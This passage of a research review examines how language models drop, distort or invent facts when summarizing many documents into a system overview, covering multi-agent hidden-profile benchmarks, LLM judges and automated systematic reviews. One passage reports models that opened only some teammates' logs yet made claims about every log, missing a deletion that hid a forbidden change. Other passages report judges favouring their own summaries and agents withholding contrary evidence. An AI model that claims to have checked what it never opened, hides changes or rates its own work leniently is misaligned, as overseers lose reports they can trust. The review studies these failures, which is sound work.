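- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly
- JSON, a structured format, with a fixed set of six fields
- three-part statements (subject, predicate, object)
- plain lists of labels and values

DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept at least 97% of the facts through all six steps in every format. Prose with the instruction preserved all of them and took 26% fewer tokens than JSON. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts. With JSON, it lost a fifth of them at the first step, when it had to convert the prose, but only about five percentage points more over the next five steps.

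Zeng also changed one name to a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name remained at the end of 83 to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and did not noticeably affect the other facts. Zeng ran this test only on the small model, and nothing else in the brief revealed the right name, so no model could have corrected it. We therefore don't know whether a stronger model would notice an error that contradicts the rest of a document. Since the strong model copied nearly everything correctly, it would presumably copy an isolated error too. If a first-layer summary wrongly described a worn valve as being in good condition, the final overview would then repeat the mistake.

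Strong models can pass on names and numbers almost perfectly, but comparable models change the certainty of many individual sentences. The instructions explain part of the difference, because Zeng asked for a complete handover and Belem asked for new wording in most tests. Models might copy qualifiers the way they copy a deadline if each had its own field, such as "number of tests" or "water temperature", but none of these studies tried this.

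### Press releases and news

People also overstate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest press releases and the media make around 30% of scientific findings sound stronger. When they applied their own measure to real news sentences about the same 397 findings, they found that journalists had raised or lowered the certainty in 24% of cases, compared with 44 to 75% for the five models writing in news style.

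This comparison is uneven because the journalists could draw on the whole paper or an interview, while each model had one sentence and an instruction to sound like a newspaper. Still, the models' higher rate makes it unlikely that they merely reproduce the average habits of science journalism. It is also unclear how certainty would change if people rewrote the same sentence five times in a row. Studies of human retelling have tracked other properties of a text, and studies of press releases compare stages at which the writers had different jobs.

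## Experiments on facts spread across documents or agents

The experiments on certainty mostly gave a model one text at a time. A system overview draws on hundreds of texts, so a fact's chance of surviving depends on how many of them contain it. Suppose a model summarizes every document separately and keeps each fact half the time. A fact in one document then has a 50% chance of reaching the next layer, while a fact in five documents has a 97% chance and will usually arrive more than once. The model that merges the summaries can easily mistake this repetition for importance. In a plant's archive, the most repeated facts may be the site's address and a standard safety notice, while a worn valve appears in only one technician's report.

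Contradictions are harder to handle when there are many sources. As with conflicting clinical studies, an overview should report both versions or prefer one, depending on details such as when and how each inspector looked.

### Points that several documents share

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can identify points that several documents share, using artificial news articles and conversations of about 750 words each. The makers of this collection had generated the documents from lists of "insights", or single pieces of information, so it was known in advance which document contained which insight.

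Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, received 2 to 10 documents and had to list the insights on a given subtopic. In a second version, they had to list only insights that at least two documents shared. GPT-4o-mini compared each listed point with the known insights. Depending on the model and the number of documents, roughly 20 to 45% of the points about news and 52 to 75% of those about conversations matched no known insight.

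Belem and colleagues call all of these points hallucinations, which makes the result sound worse than it is. They read more than 700 points themselves and sorted the errors into four types, which can overlap:

- **Pedantic** points are correct but add nothing, such as a paraphrase of the subtopic.
- **Instruction inconsistencies** are off topic, redundant or, in the second version, not shared.
- **Context inconsistencies** exaggerate or oversimplify, for instance by turning one person's opinion into a general claim.
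- **Fabrications** contradict the documents or have no support in them.

Only the last two error types are hallucinations in the usual sense. For news, 0 to 9% of the errors involved fabrications and 9 to 37% involved context inconsistencies. Most errors were true statements that did not belong in the list.

The second version is more worrying for system overviews. Error rates rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations, and 59 to 67% of the errors that the researchers read presented a statement from only one of the two documents as common to both. An overview makes the same mistake if it says "inspections repeatedly found vibration" when only one report did. A checker who looks for a supporting passage could miss the error, because that report contains one.

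The models were instructed to answer "No insights found" when the documents didn't mention a subject, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary 79% of the time and GPT-4o 44% of the time. A plant operator who gives a model a fixed list of headings should therefore expect text even under headings that the documents don't cover. Simple filters, such as deleting off-topic statements, changed the overall scores by at most 3 points in either direction.

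Some of the newest models still make claims about documents they have not opened. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed the work of up to sixteen teammates, each of whom submitted code and a test log. One teammate had deleted log entries to hide a forbidden change. In 74% of runs with sixteen teammates, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion and still made a claim about every log. They never did this with four teammates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time.

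In the control tests, the frontier models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so the problem was that they didn't always open it. This is one of the easier failures to prevent, because a program can record which documents the model opened and reject an overview that covers unopened ones.

### Minority positions in a summary

*From Single to Multi* used documents without contradictions. Opinions are convenient for studying disagreement because people expect them to differ. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life, and asked people whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. This may not be an error, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions can hardly give each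 rare opinion as much space as a common one.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, suspected that models smooth over disagreement because they decide what to keep while they are writing. Their remedy, tested on film reviews, makes the decision beforehand:

1. A model reads each review and records whether the critic liked each of seven aspects of the film, such as the plot, the script and the pacing.
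2. A program finds the overall description that disagrees least with all the reviews together.
3. A model turns the merged opinion on each aspect into a short statement, then combines the statements into a paragraph.

If Kᵢ is the record of review i, and ω is one possible set of opinions on all the aspects, the second step chooses the ω with the smallest total distance

D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ)).

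Here d measures how much ω disagrees with one review, and f combines these distances. If f adds them up and every opinion is either positive or negative, the result is a majority vote on each aspect. When seven critics like the plot and three don't, "good plot" disagrees with three reviews and "bad plot" with seven, so the result is "good plot" and omits the three critics' opinion. The result is more of a compromise if f gives extra weight to large disagreements with any single review, or if several descriptions tie and the program averages them.

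The comparison included two methods that leave the merging to the model. Fusion-of-N has the model combine all the reviews into one summary, and QA prompting has it answer questions about the reviews before summarizing them. GPT-4.1 rated how well each summary showed the critics' disagreements on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Model | Fusion-of-N | QA prompting | Merging before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
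| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | not tested | 5.1 |

Merging first greatly improved the Llama models' poor scores and made little difference to the Qwen models' scores compared with Fusion-of-N. It lowered the score of GPT-5, by far the strongest of the five models, probably because GPT-5 could describe a disagreement better from the reviews than from a condensed record of them.

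In an informal check, Aghaebe and colleagues also read the summaries for 50 films they had selected from those on which the scores had diverged. They found that merging first made the models, especially the Llama models, less likely to suppress minority views. GPT-5, working directly from the reviews, was the most systematic at labelling views as majority or minority.

The method is risky for component documents for two reasons. The first step drops anything outside the seven aspects, and a fixed list of aspects tends to omit unexpected defects. Also, knowing how opinions divide is useful for a film but can be misleading for a machine. If nine inspectors report no crack and a tenth reports one in a place where the others didn't look, the tenth is probably right.

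### The hidden-profile design

In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus published an experiment on how groups use facts that only one member knows. In a task called a hidden profile, the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right one only by combining their private facts. No member knows in advance which facts are private.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have to choose a backup pump for the winter, and every advantage counts equally.

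| Who knows it | Advantages of pump A | Advantages of pump B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | newer, quieter, cheaper to run | easier to reach |
| Only Ana | | starts in severe frost |
| Only Ben | | spare parts are on site |
| Only Carla | | can run on emergency power |

Each of them knows three advantages of pump A and two of pump B, so each prefers A. But together they know three advantages of A and four of B. If they open the meeting by stating their preferences, they will find they all agree and may stop there. Sharing two of the private facts would only produce a tie, so they have to share all three for B to come out ahead.

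Suppose the three write separate notes and a model summarizes each one. "Ana recommends pump A because it is newer, quieter and cheaper to run" is a faithful summary, and so are the other two. The merged overview will show all three recommending the wrong pump. This resembles the local-relevance argument about interaction hazards, except that each private fact here recognizably favours pump B.

Groups of people do badly at tasks where the facts are spread among their members. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups talked much more about information everyone had than about information only one member had, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had the full information. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers chose between job candidates.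 Everyone saw the same four attributes of each candidate, and each person saw two more that the others did not. Without help, 32.6% of the groups agreed on the best candidate.

With GPT-5 in the chat, 56.5% did. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued for alternatives, without knowing any of the candidates' ratings. Even when it addressed the whole group, members mentioned an average of only 2.3 of the best candidate's six private attributes, compared with 1.7 without it. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the summaries, because nearly all participants received them along with other kinds of messages.

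### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned the design into a test for language models. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. In most of them, four agents running on the same model discuss a decision. In one task, they must choose where to evacuate a town's residents. One agent knows that the river's water level is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do, much like an interaction hazard.

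Averaged over 15 models, agents with the facts spread among them were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% when the facts were spread among agents and 98.1% when one agent had them all. People also found it hard, scoring 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts on three of the tasks, compared with 23.3% and 73.3% for GPT-4.1.

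The weaker models agreed on an option before sharing their private facts. The better ones identified facts that were new to them and requested more. Telling GPT-4.1 to share all its information raised its score only to 46.7%, and extending discussions beyond 15 rounds didn't help. Larger groups tended to gain less from discussion. Groups of three agents improved by 35 percentage points and groups of seven by less than one, though the larger groups had only five tasks each.

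To find where the process failed, Li and colleagues changed how agents exchanged facts in 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents exchanged facts | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent gives one or two facts and a reason against the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent states everything it knows at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

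The last row is the strongest evidence that the models could reason with the facts once they had them. The summarizing agent helped less because it could only repeat what the others had already said. A model that writes a system overview from summaries alone has the same limitation.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only its own share of them. This selection guarantees GPT-4.1 a high score with full information, but the model could still succeed after a discussion.

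### Steering the discussion

*Consilience* adds a controller that decides what happens next in the discussion. After each message, all agents report how likely they think each answer option is. The controller uses these reports and an estimate of how much new evidence the message contained to choose one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, ask a dissenter to explain, ask for new evidence, or call on an agent who has said little. It also simulates the alternatives and overrides its choice if another move looks clearly better.

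On HiddenBench, a controller that followed fixed rules averaged 83% across 12 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to DeepSeek-v4-Pro, while agents that simply took turns averaged 26%. On 11 of the 12 models, the best of four controllers did at least as well as agents that had all the facts but did not discuss them. This is probably due to extra thinking as well as better sharing. The scores suggest that the controllers were tested on only 45 of the 65 tasks, which would make the comparison slightly uneven. Of the four moves, calling on quiet agents mattered most.

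A discussion can also fail because agents hide their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, describe this with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees goes along with it in public with probability c. If it does, it also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability a. When agents state their real views instead, the disagreement moves the group towards the right answer at a net rate γ. If nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who privately hold the right answer by

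1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ.

This factor is greater than 1, so that the correct minority grows, only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, agents can hide up to 55% of their disagreements before the group gets stuck on the wrong answer. In tests of nine models on a hidden-profile task, discussion helped less the further c rose above c*. Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share evidence for their own answer and withhold contrary evidence. An agent that reports on one component might do the same if it reaches a verdict and then selects facts to support it.

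### Newer models and real documents

The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at drawing out private facts. In one part of the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which takes some of its tasks from HiddenBench, a scripted teammate holds the decisive fact without realizing that it matters, and the model has to ask for it. Gemini 4 Argon passed 94% of the tests, Claude Opus 5.5 92%, GPT-6 Astra 91%, GPT-6.1 Sol 87% and Claude Fable 5.1 74%. Seven open-weight models averaged 30%, even though the benchmark scored each model only on tasks it could solve when given all the facts. When a model writes a system overview, reopening a component document is the equivalent of asking a teammate, but plain hierarchical merging does not allow it.

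*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to component documents by using real contracts, company filings, medical papers and program code. Each question had a minimal set of pivotal facts that settle the answer only when all are present. Across eight models, dividing these facts among agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. When each agent had to find its fact in a source text, the rate fell by another 19.9 points.

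This second loss is easy to overlook in HiddenBench because every agent receives its private fact as a short, clear statement, whereas a technician's note about the backup pump has nothing to mark the sentence that will matter later.

Reports from agents with no relevant information were surprisingly harmful. In a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave one agent all but one of the pivotal facts and a second agent the last one. When the other agents also received source texts and reported on them, the success rate was 21.2%. Deleting only those agents' reports raised it to 68.9%. It is unclear whether the reports misled the model that made the decision or there was just too much for it to read. In an archive of 400 documents, most are irrelevant to any particular danger, so a merging model could have the same problem on a larger scale.

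Very short reports also lowered success. On contracts and court cases, GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.3% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens and 78.6% with a limit of 128, while raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain. Narrow questions also caused information to be lost. On financial documents, agents tended to answer only what a coordinator asked and leave out other pivotal facts they held.

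### From group decisions to overviews

In HiddenBench, the same models failed when the facts were spread out and succeeded when they were pooled, so the models' main weakness was passing facts on rather than reasoning about them. If this carries over to system overviews, giving the final model better access to the documents should help more than replacing it with a more capable one.

It may carry over only partly, because the tasks are small. The evacuation task has eleven facts, which fit into one short message, whereas pooling the plant's archive means reading 1,000,000 tokens, and a model may overlook facts even when they are in its input. The tasks also have one correct answer out of a few options, while a shift manager's overview has no answer key and has to serve many questions, most of which nobody has asked yet.

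Hidden-profile experiments probably overstate how badly models would do on ordinary documents, because the shared facts are chosen to favour the wrong answer. What most documents in a real archive agree on is usually right, so a model that favours repeated content will often do well. It may still miss facts such as a new defect that only one person has reported.

An operator could ask for component summaries that list facts before any conclusion and include evidence against that conclusion. A program could then count how many documents support each fact and mark those with a single source, so that the merging model doesn't treat rare facts as unimportant. Nobody has tested this combination on a system overview, and the marked facts would include a lot of trivia.

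## Ratings and automatic checks of missing and invented content

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew in advance which facts the output should contain. An ordinary overview comes without such a list, so somebody has to judge it. Researchers do this in four main ways:

- People compare two summaries and choose the one they prefer.
- People rate each summary on separate dimensions, such as informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.
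- A person or a program splits the summary into single claims and checks each one against the source.
- An LLM judge does any of these jobs.

Checking single facts can produce two very different scores:

faithfulness = supported claims in the summary / all claims in the summary

recall = key facts that the summary contains / all key facts in the source

The technician's note on pump B has about five key facts: the restart time, the number of tests, the water temperature, the worn valve and the winter deadline. The summary "Pump B restarted within 10 seconds in all three tests" makes two claims. The note supports both, so the summary's faithfulness is 100%, but its recall is only 40% because it leaves out the other three facts. A manager who sees only the faithfulness score has no reason to suspect a problem with the valve.

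### Why omissions are harder to find

Omissions are harder to check for than invented statements. If an overview claims that technicians have replaced the valve, a checker can search the archive for that repair. To find an omission, the checker has to go through the source, decide which facts belong in the overview, and then look for each of them there. For the water-treatment plant, this means reading 1,000,000 tokens, which the overview was meant to make unnecessary.

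Language models are particularly bad at noticing missing content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test that gave models a document and an edited copy side by side. The models scored between 86% and 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the kind of text, but their scores dropped by an average of 57% for deletions. One proposed explanation is that models work by attending to parts of their input, and a deletion leaves nothing to attend to.

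Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on notes of medical consultations. They made 495 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a version containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. Eight versions of a judge, all using the same GPT model without reasoning, compared each note with the transcript. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94% of the time for added or altered content, but only 50 to 63% of the time for omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

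In practice a judge has only one note and must decide whether to flag it. The first two rows below are versions of the original judge, and the last two are remedies.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask eight times whether the note is faithful and complete | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Ask eight times for a score from 0 to 10 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
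| List the transcript's facts, then check each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Do both steps in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The remedies replace one vague question, whether anything is missing, with many specific ones. They still miss most omissions, and the table somewhat overstates their performance because Fox and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing results. The single call also had a budget for reasoning, which the original judges did not. Both remedies failed when a fact missing from one section still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section no longer recorded a finding that the conclusion still mentioned. A plant overview could similarly omit the worn valve from its list of defects and mention it only under next year's purchases.

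The weakness varies between models. One Gemini-based version of the judge flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 4% of the complete ones. People may not have this weakness. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, but only a quarter to a third of each.

### Model summaries against human references

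Researchers disagree about whether models already summarize better than people. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, had students compare summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human-written ones. There were five tasks with 50 items each, and two students per task. They preferred the models' summaries in all five. Annotators also counted the hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and the human ones:

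| Task | GPT-4 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 8 | 13 |
| Groups of news articles | 5 | 62 |
| News articles, summarized in another language | 16 | 15 |
| Dialogues | 5 | 15 |
| Program code | 9 | 46 |

Pu and colleagues concluded that most conventional research on summarization was "no longer necessary".

Most of the gap comes from two tasks, summarizing groups of articles and summarizing program code, where 73% and 89% of the hallucinations in the human-written summaries were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the source. Many of these additions could be true, since a programmer describing a function may know things about it that the code doesn't show.

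*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with much newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5). The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, three people rated six summaries on four dimensions and ranked them, without knowing that one was the human reference. The raters ranked the reference above a given model's summary in 66 to 90% of comparisons.

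In the separate ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, the references led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness but trailed GPT and Claude by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. Someone choosing between two texts notices immediately which one reads better, but has to go back to the source to find out which one is more complete. If the students in 2023 mostly judged by how the texts read, their preference is compatible with the newer ratings.

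This can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the newer study also preferred the references overall. Rating faithfulness and informativeness may have made them more careful when they ranked the summaries. The sources probably mattered too. When Liu and colleagues divided the research papers by length, the LLM judges rated the references 0.18 points higher than the models' summaries on informativeness for the shortest third and 0.54 points higher for the longest. The models' summaries also went from slightly ahead on coherence for the shortest papers to behind for the longest. This is a bad sign for summaries of a plant's archive, which is far longer than any research paper.

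The quality of the references also matters, because human summaries are not always a high standard. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 7 and 11 per note in the two collections. To test whether their own references distorted the result, Liu and colleagues had crowd workers write 120 new summaries, with the same instructions as the models and up to two hours for each. With these new summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on all five kinds of source.

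Another disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues normally checked claims against both the source and the web, so that true background knowledge would not count as an error. When they checked against the source alone, the models overtook the references on research papers, with 74% of the models' claims supported compared with 69% of the references' claims. The references there are news articles about the papers, and journalists often add background. On the other four kinds of source, the references still led by about 6 percentage points. Checking against the source alone is more relevant to a system overview, where even true additions are a problem.

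Liu and colleagues also had the five models write abstracts of their paper. Claude wrote that the paper used eight linguistic measures, but it used seven, and GPT named the wrong model as the closest to the human references. A reader who knew the subject well but had not read the paper would probably believe both statements.

### Biases of human and model judges

Most collections of summaries for testing automatic checkers have one human label per summary, either faithful or unfaithful. The usual rule is strict, so a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people follow this rule. Let sᵢ be 1 if the source supports sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The strict label is

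min(s₁, …, sₙ),

while someone who goes by the general impression is closer to the average,

(s₁ + … + sₙ) / n.

For an overview of 40 sentences with one false statement about a valve, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 0.975.

The collections had no human labels for single sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight models judge each sentence. The human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than the minimum for all five models on two of the four collections, and for three of the five models on the other two. Unreliable models could produce the same pattern, because one wrong verdict can change the minimum completely. To check this, Zhang and colleagues labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that the models' error rates were too low to explain the result.

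A manual review of 78 sentences gives more direct evidence. All five models had rejected these sentences, which came from summaries that people had labelled faithful, and the source did not support 61 of them. Researchers often rank automatic checkers by their agreement with human labels, so a lenient checker can rank above a strict one if people label summaries faithful despite isolated errors.

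LLM judges can be biased towards their own summaries. Liu and colleagues also used the five models as judges, but excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries. Claude's summaries scored 0.49 points below the references on faithfulness without Claude's own ratings, and 0.26 points below with them. For one judge out of five to make that difference, Claude must have been about 1.15 points more favourable to its own summaries than the other four judges were, on a scale from 1 to 5. So an operator shouldn't rely on an overall rating from the model that wrote the overview. Narrower questions may be safer, since the models in Zyskind's experiment rejected most of their own wrong claims when they compared two specific texts.

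Smaller judges seem to favour model-written text in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine models, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters, choose between a human summary and a model's summary, each about 100 words long. The judges rarely chose the human one. All but the smallest preferred the model's summary more often when its wording overlapped less with the human one. When the two were similar, the choice often depended on which came first. Fang and colleagues call the preference a bias but did not establish which summaries were better. The students in 2023 also preferred the models' summaries, so some of these choices may have been reasonable.

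The five larger judges in the study by Liu and colleagues did the reverse, ranking the references above the models' summaries in 70 to 95% of comparisons. They agreed with the human majority on 72 to 84% of pairs. An "LLM judge" score therefore means little without the name of the judge and the question it answered. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) also found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 became less reliable as judges as the summaries got better.

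### Recall at several levels of detail

A single recall score gives equal weight to a document's main point and a minor detail. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents HAMLET, a test that separates them. The researchers divided 16 new novels into pieces of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o arranged the key facts of each piece in a tree, with the central theme at the root, supporting ideas or events as branches, and specific details as leaves. It then wrote questions about each piece. Six models from 2024 received the whole book and answered the questions with short summaries.

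On average, the summaries contained 85 to 87% of the roots, 50 to 52% of the branches and 17 to 25% of the leaves. Recall was up to 10 percentage points lower for leaves from the middle of a book than for those near the beginning or end. Longer answers did not have noticeably higher recall.

Summaries are meant to leave out detail, so low recall of leaves is partly expected. More than half of the 22,333 key facts were leaves, and most of them presumably didn't matter. But in a plant's archive, a worn valve would also be a leaf, under a branch about backup pumps. A model that drops four out of five leaves has to be very good at choosing which ones to keep.

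Deng and colleagues also sorted the unsupported sentences by type. Of these, 95% added content that was not in the source and only 5% distorted the source, so the models seemed to invent plausible content much more often than they misreported what they had read. The 95% figure is probably too high, because GPT-4o checked each summary against only one piece of the book, and a true statement from another chapter would count as an addition. GPT-4o also got the best faithfulness score of the six models, but that score is weaker evidence because GPT-4o was the judge.

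### Detectors for omissions

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, look for omissions by changing the source instead of searching the summary. In one meeting transcript, nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. The method changes this to "two thirds" and measures how much less probable the summary becomes:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of summary S, X is the original source, and X′ is the source with the changed fact. The change should make a summary that mentions "nearly three quarters" much less probable but hardly affect one that mentions only "a large share", so a small Δ suggests an omission.

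Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this with four open-weight models on 80 pairs of summaries. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The method scored 0.713 to 0.779 with one changed version of each fact, and 0.764 to 0.825 with up to three. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640.

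Part of this comes from wording rather than meaning, since replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source can also change the summary's probability. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such paraphrases, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. These figures should be compared with the scores for one changed version, though the comparison is slightly uneven because four pairs had no usable paraphrase. A bigger limitation for a plant operator is that somebody has to name the fact to be checked, and anyone who already suspects that the overview omits the worn valve can search the overview for it.

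*OmitEHR*, by Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), tries to find the important facts as well. It separates salience (whether a fact belongs in the summary) from coverage (whether it is there):

1. Collect past hospital records with the summaries that clinicians wrote of them.
2. Train a small model to predict which sentences of a record a clinician would include.
3. For a new record, select the 100 sentences with the highest predictions.
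4. Have a language model check whether the new summary covers each of them, and flag those that it doesn't.

In *OmitEHR*, two clinicians reviewed the top ten flagged sentences for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician considered 56% of these sentences meaningful omissions, compared with 33% when GPT-5-mini judged salience instead of the trained model. Both clinicians agreed on 28%, compared with 7% for GPT-5-mini. Lin and colleagues also cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations, so omissions may well be the larger problem in practice.

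These results measure how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many omissions *OmitEHR* missed. Measuring that would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per patient. Half of the omissions that one clinician confirmed were not confirmed by the other, which shows how subjective salience is. Models also disagree about it. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details, the models' agreement was barely above chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect), and a written set of criteria helped raise it to 0.66.

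The method would be hard to transfer to a plant because a plant doesn't have thousands of past overviews to learn from. Even if it did, a model trained on them would learn what earlier writers considered important, including their blind spots, and could easily give a low score to a kind of defect that nobody had reported before.

### What a good score means for an overview

A flag from a good omission check is much more informative than the lack of one. If half of all overviews leave out something important, and the best method from Fox and colleagues works as well on overviews as on medical notes, a flag raises the chance of a real omission from 50% to 86%, while the lack of a flag lowers it only to 40%.

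A faithfulness score of 95% on a 40-sentence overview means that two sentences lack support. The score doesn't show whether those sentences concern a minor detail, such as the paint, or an important part, such as a valve. If the score comes from a checker that researchers selected for its agreement with human labels, more than two sentences may be unsupported.

Scores are most useful for comparing two overviews of the same documents, with the same judge and the same questions. The judge should not be the model that wrote either overview. Even then, a small difference in scores could come from style or the order of presentation. An overall preference is the weakest evidence, because the judge may choose the overview that reads better over the more accurate one.

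To measure completeness, the operator could start from a list that doesn't depend on the summarizer, such as the 30 open safety defects in the maintenance records, and have a model check whether the overview mentions each one. If the overview mentions only 27, a shift manager can act on the result because the check identifies the three missing defects. The check would still miss unrecorded defects and interaction hazards, which a list of individual defects doesn't contain.

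## Screening, data extraction and pooling in automated systematic reviews

A systematic review answers a question by collecting every study that meets criteria set in advance. Medical guidelines often rest on such reviews. If the reviewers also combine the studies' numbers into one estimate, that part is a meta-analysis. The work has seven stages:

1. Write a protocol that states the question, which studies qualify and which outcomes matter.
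2. Search databases for every record that might qualify.
3. Screen the records, first by title and abstract, then by full text.
4. Extract the data from each included study, such as the number of patients and deaths in each group.
5. Assess each study's risk of bias, for example from patients who dropped out.
6. Pool the results into one estimate.
7. Grade how certain the evidence is as a whole, and write the report.

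Lin and Yeh (2026), in *meta-pipe*, put the cost of a traditional review at about 1,100 working hours over 67 weeks.

A systematic review is a kind of system overview whose component documents are studies. It makes a good test because written rules cover most of the stages, and researchers can compare each stage with a finished human review. A plant operator has no such rules or finished overview. Reviews are also easier in some ways than a plant's archive, since each addresses one narrow question and the studies mostly follow the same format.

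### Screening

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a model screens. Sensitivity is the share of relevant records it keeps, and specificity is the share of irrelevant records it rejects.

In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, Zou, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI models on a hospital platform to repeat the screening for two published reviews on liver disease. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 96% on the 703 records for the first review, on the drug carvedilol, and 86% and 99% on the 370 records for the second, on blood thinners for clots in the portal vein. The two screenings took 3 and 2 hours, compared with an estimated 62 and 30 hours by hand, and cost about $120 in total.

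The sensitivity figures are uncertain because few of the records were relevant. They are consistent with the model missing one of 14 relevant studies in one case and three of 22 in the other, with 95% intervals of 66 to 100% and 65 to 97%. Missing a study is also a more serious error than wrongly including a record, because no later stage can recover the study, while a reviewer can exclude the record in a few minutes.

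*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models on a much larger review, with 42,981 records about automating literature reviews. Stating both inclusion and exclusion criteria in the prompt improved the average screening score by 29%. When several models voted with a low bar for inclusion, they kept every relevant record in the test set. Applying the same vote to the other 40,981 records left about a tenth for people to read.

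The perfect score came from a test set with at most 52 relevant records. Zabaleta and Lin also checked 500 of the 36,816 records that the vote had rejected, and two were relevant. At that rate of 0.4%, which they describe as low, the rejected records would include almost 150 relevant papers, compared with the 1,819 they found. The sensitivity was therefore probably closer to 93% than to 100%, although two papers are too few for a precise estimate.

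For full texts, their best model again kept every relevant paper, and 91% of the papers it accepted qualified. Accepting every paper would have done nearly as well, because 86% of the papers in the hand-labelled set qualified.

### Extraction

Extraction is less reliable than screening, and accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fact. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 fill in 21 fields for each of 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19. Human reviewers had taken about a year to do the same. GPT-4.1 matched their final answers 78% of the time and GPT-5.0 82%. The extraction cost less than $10 per model.

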